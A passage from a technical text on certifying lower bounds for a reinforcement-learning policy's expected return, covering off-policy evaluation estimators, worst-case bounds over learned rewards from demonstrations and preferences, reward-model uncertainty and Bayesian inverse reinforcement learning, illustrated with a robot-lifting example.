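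L = M − √((1 − δ)d₂ / δn),

where M is now the mean weighted return. The weights need no upper limit, but d₂ must be finite. For actions drawn from normal distributions, this means that the evaluation policy's variance has to be less than twice the behaviour policy's.

The ratio n/d₂ is the effective sample size, roughly the number of rollouts of the evaluation policy that would be as informative as the n logged trajectories. For the lifting example, the table shows how many trajectories are needed under each bound for an allowance of 0.22, the largest that would let a mean of 0.72 pass the threshold of 0.5.

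| Probability of the preferred action | Largest weight | d₂ | Effective size of 1,000 trajectories | Needed by Hoeffding | Needed by Metelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same policy) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 31 | 393 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 2.19 | 456 | 45,000 | 860 |
| 0.9 | 127,482 | 19,810 | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 7.8 million |
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 410 million |

When the two policies are the same, Hoeffding's inequality is much better than Cantelli's, which doesn't use the range of the returns. Cantelli's bound also loosens quickly as the confidence level rises, because its factor √((1 − δ)/δ) grows from 4.4 at 95% to 32 at 99.9%. But even a modest difference between the policies is enough to make Cantelli's inequality the better one.

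In the example, the ratios have the same distribution in every state, so d₂ can be calculated directly. In general, d₂ depends on which states a trajectory visits, and therefore on the unknown environment. A team can still bound d₂ by k^H if the mean squared ratio is at most k in every state. Replacing d₂ with an estimate from the log would remove the guarantee, because the estimate is too low when the log lacks the rare large weights. Metelli and colleagues reject Student's t for a similar reason, since the variance it uses would also come from the weighted data.

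### Self-normalised weights

If every logged return were 0.72, the mean weighted return would be 0.72 times the average weight. The average weight has an expected value of 1 but can be far from 1 in a given log. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes this source of noise:

M_SN = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This estimate always lies between the smallest and largest logged returns. But the division biases the estimate and makes its terms depend on each other, so the usual inequalities for averages of independent terms no longer apply.

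Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a valid bound for problems with a single decision. The policy sees a context, such as a user's profile, and chooses one action. Their bound has the form

L = B(M_SN − ε) − √(x / 2n), with confidence 1 − 2e^(−x),

where any negative difference counts as zero. The term ε measures how much the estimate would move if one redrew the weights one at a time. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for bias and falls as the policies diverge. The last term allows for the limited number of contexts. To compute B and ε, the method repeatedly draws new actions from the behaviour policy in the logged contexts and recalculates the weights.

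The proof requires a reward of 1 for exactly one correct action in each context and 0 for all the others. The repeated draws also limit the method to single decisions. In a 20-step lift, a different first action would lead to different later states, which the log doesn't record.

Kuzborskij and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real data, and better for choosing among policies. This advantage depends on the two policies being mismatched and the weights being heavy-tailed. If the policies are the same and M_SN is 0.72, their formula subtracts about 0.30 at 1,000 decisions and 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.039.

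### Doubly robust estimates

A prediction of the return can absorb much of the noise, with importance weights correcting only the prediction's errors. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted return after taking action a in state s, and let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s, a) over the evaluation policy's actions. For a single decision with ratio ρ and reward r, the doubly robust estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ(r − Q̂(s, a)).

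For example, suppose that action A always earns 0.8 and action B always earns 0.3. The evaluation policy takes A with probability 0.9, so its expected return is 0.75, and the behaviour policy takes each action half the time. Plain importance sampling gives 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 when the logged action is A and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 when it is B. The mean is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Now suppose a model predicts 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. Using the model alone gives 0.67, which is too low. The doubly robust estimate is 0.67 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.85 when the logged action is A and 0.67 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65 when it is B, so the mean is still 0.75 but the standard deviation falls to 0.10.

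*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extends the estimate to many steps by working backwards from the end of the trajectory. At each step, it replaces r with the reward plus the discounted doubly robust estimate for the rest of the trajectory. The result is unbiased for any Q̂, as long as the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct and the team fits Q̂ to separate data. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

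Even a perfect Q̂ removes only the variance that comes from the choice of actions. The randomness of the rewards and the environment remains, and the weights still multiply it. Jiang and Li show that, if one assumes nothing about the structure of the environment, their doubly robust estimator in some cases reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have.

Hoeffding's inequality can certify a lower bound using the range of the estimate, but strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, and practitioners use normal approximations instead. In experiments on safe policy improvement, replacing importance sampling with the doubly robust estimator let the agent accept good policies more readily, with the same safety against bad ones.

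The normal approximation is riskier for a doubly robust estimate than for plain importance sampling. Weighted returns that are never negative have their long tail on the high side, which is the safe side for a lower bound, but a doubly robust estimate can have its long tail on the low side. Suppose the evaluation policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes 1% of the time, and the model predicts a return of 0.8 for that action when the true return is 0.4. The doubly robust value is 0.8 for 99% of logged decisions and 0.8 + 100 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −39.2 for the rest. A log of 30 decisions has a 74% chance of not containing the rare action. All 30 values are then 0.8, so the normal interval has zero width and the lower bound is 0.8, twice the true return.

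### Confidence sets for the value function

Some methods avoid multiplying ratios by working with the evaluation policy's true value function Q, which gives the policy's expected return after each state and action. Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets Q(s, a) equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of Q at the next state and the evaluation policy's next action. Each logged transition provides a noisy test of this equation, whichever policy produced it.

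Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turn these tests into a lower bound on expected return:

1. Choose a class of functions and assume that it contains the true Q.
2. For each function in the class, compute the kernel Bellman loss, which combines the errors in the Bellman equation over all pairs of logged transitions. Pairs of similar states and actions count for more.
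3. Keep the functions whose loss is below a threshold λ that the true Q satisfies with high probability.
4. Among these, find the function that gives the lowest expected return from the initial states, and subtract an allowance for sampling those states.

The method needs pairs of transitions because the squared error of a single transition can be positive from the environment's randomness alone, even when the equation holds. It does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities or a model of the environment, so it can use logs from an unknown mixture of policies.

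Feng and colleagues tested the bounds on two simulated control tasks. The interval averaged over 50 trials contained the true return, but this does not show how often the individual intervals contained it. The intervals narrowed with more data or fewer features in the function class, and changed little when the behaviour policy became more random. A smaller function class is more likely to leave out the true Q-function, and then the interval can exclude the true return however much data there is.

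The general threshold, λ, is very loose. With γ = 0.95, a 10% failure probability and 1,000 transitions, the formula sets λ at about 178 times the square of the largest reward. A function that predicts zero everywhere has a loss of at most the square of the largest reward, so the data can't exclude it. At this sample size, a narrow interval requires a restrictive function class or a sharper threshold.

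### Fitted models of the environment

A team can also fit a model of the environment to the log and run the evaluation policy in the model as often as it likes. This makes the error from finite rollouts negligible but adds an error from the model.

The simulation lemma turns a bound on the error in the model's transition probabilities into a bound on the error in its predicted return. Suppose that after every state and action, the fitted and true probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most d. We can then pair a run in the model with a run in the real environment so that they stay identical with probability at least 1 − d at each step. The chance that they separate within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − d)^H, which is no more than Hd. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the expected returns differ by no more than this chance. With d = 0.01 and 20 steps, the model's prediction could be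 off by 0.18, which leaves little of the 0.22 available in the example.

The error grows in proportion to the horizon, while importance weights grow exponentially with it. If instead each step gives a reward of up to 1 with discount factor γ, the error is at most γd/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps that matter and the other from the largest possible return. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, where returns can range from 0 to 100. Jiang and Li prove a bound of the same form for a version of their estimator that relies on fitted transition probabilities. If ε is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, the bias is at most εV_max(γ + γ² + … + γ^H), where V_max is the largest predicted value.

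A small d takes a lot of data. Even for one state and action with only two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 samples to estimate the probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The limit must also hold for every state and action the evaluation policy may reach, including those the behaviour policy rarely visits.

In large problems, many states and actions never occur in the log, so designers choose a form for the model and let it generalise. If no model of that form matches the true environment, more data will not remove the resulting bias. Jiang and Li consider estimates that rely only on fitted models untrustworthy because this bias is generally hard to quantify from data.

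Suppose a lift returns 0.735 without a slip and 0 with one. The log holds 10,000 slow lifts of 20 steps each, with a slip probability of 0.1% per step. The evaluation policy moves faster and has a slip probability of 2% per step, but the model assumes one slip rate for all speeds, so it predicts a return of 0.735 × 0.999²⁰ = 0.72. The true expected return is 0.735 × 0.98²⁰ = 0.49, which is below the threshold.

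Bootstrapping does not detect this error. In *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), Hanna, Stone and Niekum propose two approximate bounds that combine the bootstrap with learned models. They argue that exact bounds from importance sampling need too much data for fields such as robotics. The direct form of the idea fits a model to each resample of the log and uses the 5th percentile of the evaluation policy's expected returns in these models as the bound. In the slip example, the log contains about 200 slips, enough to estimate the average slip rate closely, and the bound is about 0.719. This bound correctly accounts for the finite log, but every model has the same error about speed.

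### Certificates with an estimated environment

One can also look for the worst environment consistent with the data instead of resampling. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) do this for a related quantity, the probability that a policy's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. They assume that the rewards and costs are known and only the transition probabilities must be estimated.

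The method samples n next states for each state and action and builds a confidence set around the observed frequencies. It then works backwards in time, tracking the state and the remaining budget. At each step, it chooses the probabilities from the confidence set that make an overrun most likely. It rounds the budget down and the costs up, so rounding can only raise the computed probability of an overrun.

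The sets are designed to include outcomes that never occurred in the samples. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, each with at most two possible next states. At 95% confidence, an outcome absent from all 1,500 samples of one pair could still have a probability of almost 1%. Because all the sets hold simultaneously, the certificate is also valid for a policy the team chooses after seeing the data.

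Lu and Yi tested the method on the control of a battery in a simulated 14-node power network, with a limit of 15% on the probability of excessive overload. At 1,500 samples per state and action it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and at 5,000 it found the best permitted policy in all 60. A baseline that bounded the expected cost instead returned no policy at any tested size up to 10,000. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that the theory requires grows as

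|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the accepted loss of return, and ρ is the safety margin on the overrun probability. They prove that no method can do substantially better in these terms. The guarantee requires samples from every state and action, which a log of someone else's policy seldom provides, and a known limit on the number of possible next states.

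The method ranks policies by their estimated return but gives no lower bound on the expected return. A bound on an overrun probability can imply one, however. If returns are never negative and are certified to fall below 0.7 with probability at most 15%, the expected return is at least 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595. One could also run the same backward calculation on the return itself, choosing the probabilities that make its expected value lowest.

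### Choosing the policy that collects the data

A team that can still gather new data may choose the behaviour policy, and running the evaluation policy itself is usually not the most efficient choice. For a single decision, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate is smallest when

β(a) is proportional to π(a)|q(a)|,

where q(a) is the expected reward of action a. In the example with rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, this gives A a probability of 0.72/0.75 = 0.96 and B a probability of 0.04. The weighted reward is 0.75 for either action, so one sample gives the exact answer. To find this policy, though, one would already have to know q.

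Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, use old logs to approximate the best behaviour policy for problems with many steps. That policy depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate, so they optimise each step as if the evaluation policy would make all later choices. The probability of each action is proportional to π(a|s) times the square root of a quantity that combines the squared value of the action with the variance of the return that follows.

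They prove that this quantity is a value function of the evaluation policy, with r replaced by 2rQ − r². Standard methods for fitting value functions to logged data can therefore learn it without a model of the environment. The exact version never has higher variance than running the evaluation policy. If the learned version is inaccurate, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased, as long as the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the evaluation policy might take.

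The lower variance tightens only bounds that depend on it. Hoeffding's allowance may grow, because reweighting can widen the range. The best policy for collecting data can also be dangerous. Suppose the lifting policy takes a safe action worth 0.72 with probability 0.98 and a harmful one worth −20 with probability 0.02. The formula gives the harmful action a probability of 36%. Liu and colleagues' criterion would cut the variance to about a seventh, but more than a third of the test lifts would injure someone. The team could therefore use this behaviour policy only in a simulator or on a dummy.

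## Worst-case bounds over every reward the data allow

The bounds so far cover only sampling error, so with a learned reward they can lie far above the true expected return J. One response is to stop relying on a single estimate of the reward. Let W be the set of reward weights w that the data leave open, and report the lowest return that any of them gives the policy:

L = min over w in W of w·Φ.

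If W contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, then L is a certificate at that level. It also holds for all policies at once, because the bound is valid for every policy whenever W contains the true weights. We assume for now that the feature expectations Φ are known, as if the team had unlimited rollouts, so that only reward-model error remains.

Suppose the lifting robot's reward depends on three features, height, steadiness and gentleness, each with a total between 0 and 1 per lift. The evaluation policy's totals average 0.91, 0.87 and 0.45. If the team knows only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the worst-case reward puts all the weight on gentleness, so L is 0.45. Syed and Schapire propose choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return when nobody can demonstrate the task, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. The team needs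 data about the reward to certify that this robot's policy is above the threshold of 0.5.

### Feature gaps from demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policy with the demonstrator. Let Φ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations and J_E the demonstrator's true expected return. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

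J_E − J = w·(Φ_E − Φ) ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖Φ_E − Φ‖₂ ≤ ‖Φ_E − Φ‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of its absolute values. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals therefore earns almost the same return, even if nobody ever finds out what the reward is.

Brown and Niekum derive a tighter bound by solving for the worst reward directly. With a fixed budget of weight, an adversary does most damage by spending all of it on the feature where the two policies differ most, so

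J_E − J ≤ the largest absolute gap in any feature.

If the demonstrator's totals are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, the gaps in the example are 0.04, −0.02 and 0.15. The Euclidean bound is 0.157, and the bound from the largest gap is 0.15. The difference between the two bounds grows with the number of features. With 100 gaps of 0.1 each, the Euclidean bound is 1 and the largest-gap bound is 0.1.

Measuring the demonstrator's outcomes turns this gap into a lower bound on the policy's return. If the demonstrator's true expected return is at least 0.8, as in the earlier example, the policy's is at least 0.65. The demonstrator has to be optimal only if the team wants to read the gap as a bound on policy loss.

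The absolute value in the bound penalises the policy for being steadier than the demonstrator, because the true reward might count steadiness as bad. Syed and Schapire remove this penalty by assuming the designers know the sign of each weight. Then only shortfalls lower the bound, and a policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature has a certified return above the demonstrator's. They treat choosing a policy as a game against an opponent who picks the reward, and prove that the best policy in this game does at least as well as the demonstrator under every permitted reward.

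### How many demonstrations the bound needs

The team knows Φ_E only from m demonstrations. With feature values between −1 and 1 at each step, a discounted feature total has a range of 2/(1 − γ). Applying Hoeffding's inequality in both directions to each of k features, with a union bound over all of them, shows that every estimated total is within e of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

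m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (e(1 − γ))².

This is the form of the bound that Syed and Schapire prove for their learning algorithm. To guarantee a policy within ε of the demonstrator, they set e = ε/3, assuming that the algorithm has no other errors. Abbeel and Ng require

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

The extra factor of k comes from using Euclidean distance, because k errors of size e can combine into a vector of length e√k. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on grid worlds with 64 features and γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 there with 95% confidence would take about 10 million demonstrations by their formula and 1.4 million by Syed and Schapire's. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call both bounds too loose to use in practice, and Brown and Niekum's experiments support this.

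The lifting example is easier because the totals lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluation policy is fixed. The bound on the demonstrator's return already uses 2.5% of the permitted 5% error, which leaves 2.5% for the features. With 30 demonstrations, the allowance for each feature total is

√(ln(6/0.025) / 60) = 0.30,

so the certified return falls from 0.65 to 0.35. The policy would need 122 demonstrations to pass. Extra features are cheap in this respect: 3,000 of them instead of three would make the allowance only 1.5 times as large. But each new feature also gives the adversary another place to look for a gap.

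### Rewards that nobody would hold

Brown and Niekum show what the adversary can do in a simulated driving task. The features record which lane the car is in and whether it is in a collision. In the single 100-step demonstration, the car changes lanes at random, stays on the road and never hits another car. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions for three policies, none of which leaves the road.

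| Policy | Collisions | Bound on policy loss from the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 |
| Changes lanes at random, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 |

The bound ranks the only safe policy last because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The worst-case reward puts all its weight on this difference and none on collisions. Collisions take up fewer steps than lane positions do, so even the policy that seeks them out has a smaller gap from the demonstrator.

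A driver whose reward depended only on the lane would move to the best lane and stay there. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, which is strong evidence against that reward, but the bound ignores this evidence because it uses only the feature totals, not the individual choices.

The same thing happens in the lifting example. The bound of 0.65 comes from a reward that depends only on gentleness, under which the demonstrator would score 0.60. But the team has measured the demonstrator's return at 0.8 or more. Minimising w·Φ over only the weights that give the demonstrator at least 0.8 is a small linear program, and it raises the bound to 0.713 if the demonstrator's feature totals are known exactly.

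The team can add more constraints of this kind. If the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward must satisfy w·Φ_E ≥ w·Φ_j for every alternative policy j, which rules out the lane-only rewards above. But if the demonstrator makes mistakes, the true reward may violate one of these constraints and be excluded from the set, and the bound can then be too high. Allowing some slack in the constraints protects against this but readmits some of the implausible rewards.

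### A confidence set from preferences

When the data are preferences, the set W can come from a statistical model of how people choose. For each comparison, let x be the first trajectory's feature totals minus the second's. With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first trajectory is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). The fitted weights ŵ maximize the probability of the observed choices.

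Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the true weights lie near ŵ in the directions that the comparisons tested. Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over all comparisons, a matrix that records how much the compared trajectories differed in each direction. If A is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

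(w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ) ≤ β², where β = C√(k + ln(1/δ)) / κ.

Here β is a radius, not the behaviour policy, C is a constant, and κ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. The proof has three steps:

1. The log-likelihood curves downward by at least κ in each direction, in proportion to how much the comparisons varied it. Moving away from its peak therefore has a measurable cost.
2. At the true weights, the slope of the log-likelihood is a sum of independent errors with mean zero, each being the difference between a person's choice and its probability. A concentration inequality limits the size of this sum.
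3. A curve with a small slope at the true weights and strong curvature must have its peak nearby, and ŵ is the peak.

The set is an ellipsoid around ŵ, narrow in well-tested directions and wide in others. To find the lowest return over it, let v be the difference between the evaluation policy's feature expectations and those of a reference policy. Write w = ŵ + u with uᵀAu ≤ β². By Cauchy–Schwarz,

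u·v = (A^(1/2)u)·(A^(−1/2)v) ≥ −β√(vᵀA⁻¹v),

and some u in the set reaches this limit. The lower bound on the policy's advantage over the reference is therefore

ŵ·v − β‖v‖, where ‖v‖ = √(vᵀA⁻¹v).

A reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in return. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has x = (0, ±1), so the data give no information about the first weight, and the penalty on either action's own features is unbounded. Subtracting the other action's features cancels the first feature and makes the penalty finite. They recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses the same confidence set but measures returns against a reference policy. If the threshold is absolute,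 the best reference is a policy whose true return the team has measured.

### Two policies with the same predicted return

Suppose the reward has two features, steadiness and gentleness, with fitted weights of 0.5 each. The reference is the lifting policy already in use, whose true expected return is known to be 0.37. We can set β = 1, because dividing A by β² rescales the ellipsoid to radius 1. Most of the comparisons were between steady and unsteady lifts, so let A = diag(100, 1). The team has two candidate policies, one that improves on the reference mainly in steadiness and one that improves on it mainly in gentleness.

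| Policy | v | Predicted return | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.117 | 0.603 |
| Gentler | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.600 | 0.120 |

The penalties are √(0.36/100 + 0.01/1) and √(0.01/100 + 0.36/1). The two policies score equally under the learned reward, but only the steadier one has a bound above the threshold of 0.5, with a margin of 0.103 for sampling error. The gentler policy may be just as good, but its bound is low because it differs from the reference in a way that people were seldom asked about.

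More comparisons of the old kind would hardly help, since even a hundred times as much information about steadiness would lower the gentler policy's penalty by less than 0.0001. With 7.5 times as much information about gentleness, the penalty would fall to 0.22, the most that the threshold allows. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about the pairs with the largest √(xᵀA⁻¹x), which are those whose difference is least well covered by past comparisons. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies a related rule to logged data. It keeps the policies that could still be optimal and queries the pair on which the rewards in the confidence set disagree most.

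### The size of the radius

Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified, so the theorem gives the radius's scaling but not its value. The factor 1/κ can be very large. It is 4 if people are always undecided, but about 150 if returns can differ by as much as 5, a gap at which people prefer the higher-return trajectory 99.3% of the time. The proof applies this worst-case factor to every comparison, including close ones.

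A practical alternative is to weight each xxᵀ by its own fitted p(1 − p). With many comparisons, ŵ is approximately normal around the true weights, and its covariance is the inverse of the weighted matrix. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes intervals based on this approximation. Like intervals based on Student's t, they are much tighter than the proven bound but can fail with little data.

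If the team fixes the policy before seeing the comparisons, it needs to bound the error in only one direction, v, and the radius at 95% confidence is 1.64. If it chooses the policy after seeing them, it needs a bound that holds for every policy at once, which increases the radius to 2.45 with two features and 11.2 with 100.

Zhu and colleagues extend the ellipsoid to demonstrations by treating each one as a choice among all the trajectories the demonstrator could have taken. They assume a deterministic environment. The ellipsoid's radius grows in proportion to the number of possible trajectories, which is 1,048,576 for a 20-step lift with two actions per step, so this bound is no more practical than the ones based on feature gaps.

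### What the comparisons have to cover

The bound is useful only if ‖v‖ is small, which requires comparisons that vary the features in which the policy differs from the reference. The literature calls this a coverage condition, in a different sense from the coverage of a confidence bound. The condition concerns only the policy under evaluation, so the comparisons don't have to cover everything a robot could do.

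If no comparison varied some direction of v, A has no inverse and the ellipsoid extends to infinity in that direction. The data then don't limit the loss, so any limit has to come from a prior restriction on the weights. Zhu and colleagues assume that the length of w is at most B, add a small multiple of the identity matrix to A, and increase the radius to match. The bound stays valid, but its penalty for the untested direction depends on B and doesn't shrink with more comparisons of the same kind.

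When each trajectory has its own unknown return instead of a weighted sum of features, the condition depends on which trajectories people compared. Two trajectories are linked if someone compared them. If no chain of links connects the policy's trajectories to the reference's, the data give no information about their difference in return. If the chain depends on a few comparisons, the data determine that difference only roughly.

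Poor coverage loosens a worst-case bound, but it can lead to a bad policy when the policy is chosen by its fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound instead gives a loss that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their simulations show the same difference with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size.

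### Errors in the reward and preference models

Unlike poor coverage, a wrong model can make the bound invalid, for example when the true reward isn't linear in the chosen features. For bounds from feature gaps, the correction is easy to calculate. If the reward of every state is within ε_R of some linear reward, each policy's return changes by at most ε_R/(1 − γ), so subtracting 2ε_R/(1 − γ) restores the bound. Syed and Schapire include this term in their guarantee. With ε_R = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the term is 2 on a scale of 0 to 100. However, demonstrations don't reveal ε_R.

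When the reward is learned from preferences, a missing feature also distorts the fitted weights. Suppose people dislike fast lifts, speed is not among the features, and the gentle lifts in the comparisons were also slow. The fitted weight on gentleness then includes the preference for slowness, so a gentle but fast policy scores too high. More comparisons of this kind shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong weights, so the bound becomes more likely to fail as the data grow.

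An error in the preference model can do similar damage. Suppose two kinds of lift differ in return by 2, but half the annotators answer at random. Annotators then choose the better lift 69% of the time instead of 88%, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices estimates the difference as 0.8. If a policy is better than the reference, this error makes the bound conservative. But a policy that is worse by 2 appears worse by only 0.8, so with enough comparisons the bound is 1.2 too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) addresses part of this problem by fitting a single reward to annotators who differ in how rationally they choose, and quantifying the uncertainty in the result.

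### Neural reward models

The ellipsoid depends on features that stay fixed while the weights are fitted, but training a neural reward model usually changes both. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for nonlinear rewards, with an extra error term proportional to the limit on the reward's curvature in its parameters. This term doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

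Later work often returns to the linear case by treating the network's internal features as fixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does so in its theoretical analysis, which takes the lowest reward within the same ellipsoid. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a Bayesian counterpart, which puts a normal distribution over the last layer's weights and needs only one pass through the network and a matrix–vector product per response. The calculation leaves out any error in the features. If the network represents two lifts identically when people would value them differently, no choice of last-layer weights can give them different rewards.

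The same paper's other option is to train several networks and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. However, networks with similar designs and the same training data can agree on the same wrong answer. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models give no measure of uncertainty, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models are often overconfident on inconsistent labels and on inputs unlike their training data.

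*RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for evaluating the accuracy and calibration of models that output upper and lower bounds on the reward of each response. Averaging such lower bounds over a policy's rollouts gives a valid bound on its expected return if they all hold together, but that bound is loose. In the two-feature example, suppose half of a policy's rollouts exceed the reference by 1 in gentleness and the other half fall short by 0.8. Penalising each rollout separately lowers the bound by 0.9 on average, while penalising the mean difference of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.1. The second penalty is smaller because an error in the weight for gentleness raises the score of some rollouts and lowers that of others. A bound on expected return should therefore use the averaged features where the model provides them.

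These methods don't yet give dependable confidence sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several of them, including ensembles, random dropout of network units and conformal intervals, which use held-out data to set their width, on three preference datasets. Most were better than no uncertainty estimate at identifying the responses that the model scored accurately, but their performance varied between datasets and measures. The guarantee for conformal intervals holds only on average over new data from the same distribution as the held-out data. It doesn't extend to the very different trajectories that a policy under evaluation may produce.

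## Bounds from a posterior distribution over rewards

A worst-case bound treats every reward in the confidence set alike, so one implausible reward at the edge of the set can determine the bound. A posterior distribution instead weights each reward by how well it explains the data. The lower bound is then a low quantile of the policy's expected return over rewards sampled from the posterior. In finance, this quantile is called Value at Risk (VaR).

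If the posterior in the previous section's lifting example is normal, with a mean of 0.5 for both weights and standard deviations of 0.041 for steadiness and 0.41 for gentleness, its 95% region is the same ellipsoid as before. The 5th percentile of the expected return is 0.64 for the steadier policy and 0.32 for the gentler one, compared with worst-case bounds of 0.60 and 0.12. The percentiles are higher because they cover errors in one direction only.

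### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assumes that a demonstrator with reward r takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, r) = e^(cQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(cQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At c = 0 the choices are random. If two actions differ in Q by 0.05, the demonstrator takes the better one 62% of the time at c = 10 and 99.3% of the time at c = 100.

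The likelihood of a reward is the product of these probabilities over all demonstrated state-action pairs, and multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant. No formula describes the result, so the method draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start with some reward weights w.
2. Propose a small random change to w.
3. Find the optimal Q-values under the new weights and compute their likelihood.
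4. Move to the new weights if they have a higher posterior probability. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.
5. Repeat the last three steps thousands of times.

In the long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. The method takes a lot of computation because the third step solves a complete planning problem for every proposal. But unlike the feature-gap bounds, the likelihood uses individual choices. The demonstrations can also be fragments, or even unconnected state-action pairs.

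### A confidence bound on the Value at Risk

Brown and Niekum apply this to policy loss. For each sampled reward rᵢ, they compute

Zᵢ = (return of the best policy under rᵢ) − (return of the evaluation policy under rᵢ).

The α-VaR of the loss is its α-quantile, the value that the loss is at or below with posterior probability α. Because the danger is in high losses, α is 0.95 or 0.99 here, whereas a lower bound on return uses the 5th or 1st percentile.

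With 1,000 samples sorted in ascending order, the obvious estimate of the 95th percentile is the 950th value, but it is too low about half the time. To be on the safe side, one has to move up the list. The number of samples that fall below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α). Brown and Niekum approximate it by a normal distribution and take the value at position

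k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, this is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st value.

The formula slightly overstates the confidence. An exact binomial calculation gives the 961st value a confidence of 94.0%, and the 962nd is the first to exceed 95%. The calculation also assumes independent samples, but successive states of a Markov chain are correlated. Brown and Niekum therefore discarded the first 100 of 10,000 steps and kept every 20th step after that, which leaves 495 samples. That is enough for the 0.99-VaR. With fewer than 299 independent samples, even the largest would not be a 95% bound on it.

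### Tests on grid worlds and driving

To check the bound against known rewards, Brown and Niekum generated 200 navigation tasks on a 9 × 9 grid. Each cell has one of eight terrain types, and the agent moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. For each task, they drew a true reward at random and used an optimal policy for that reward to generate 100-step demonstrations. They took the evaluation policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm so that they could compare the VaR bound with Syed and Schapire's Hoeffding-style bound for the same algorithm. The table gives the average upper bounds on policy loss.

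| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

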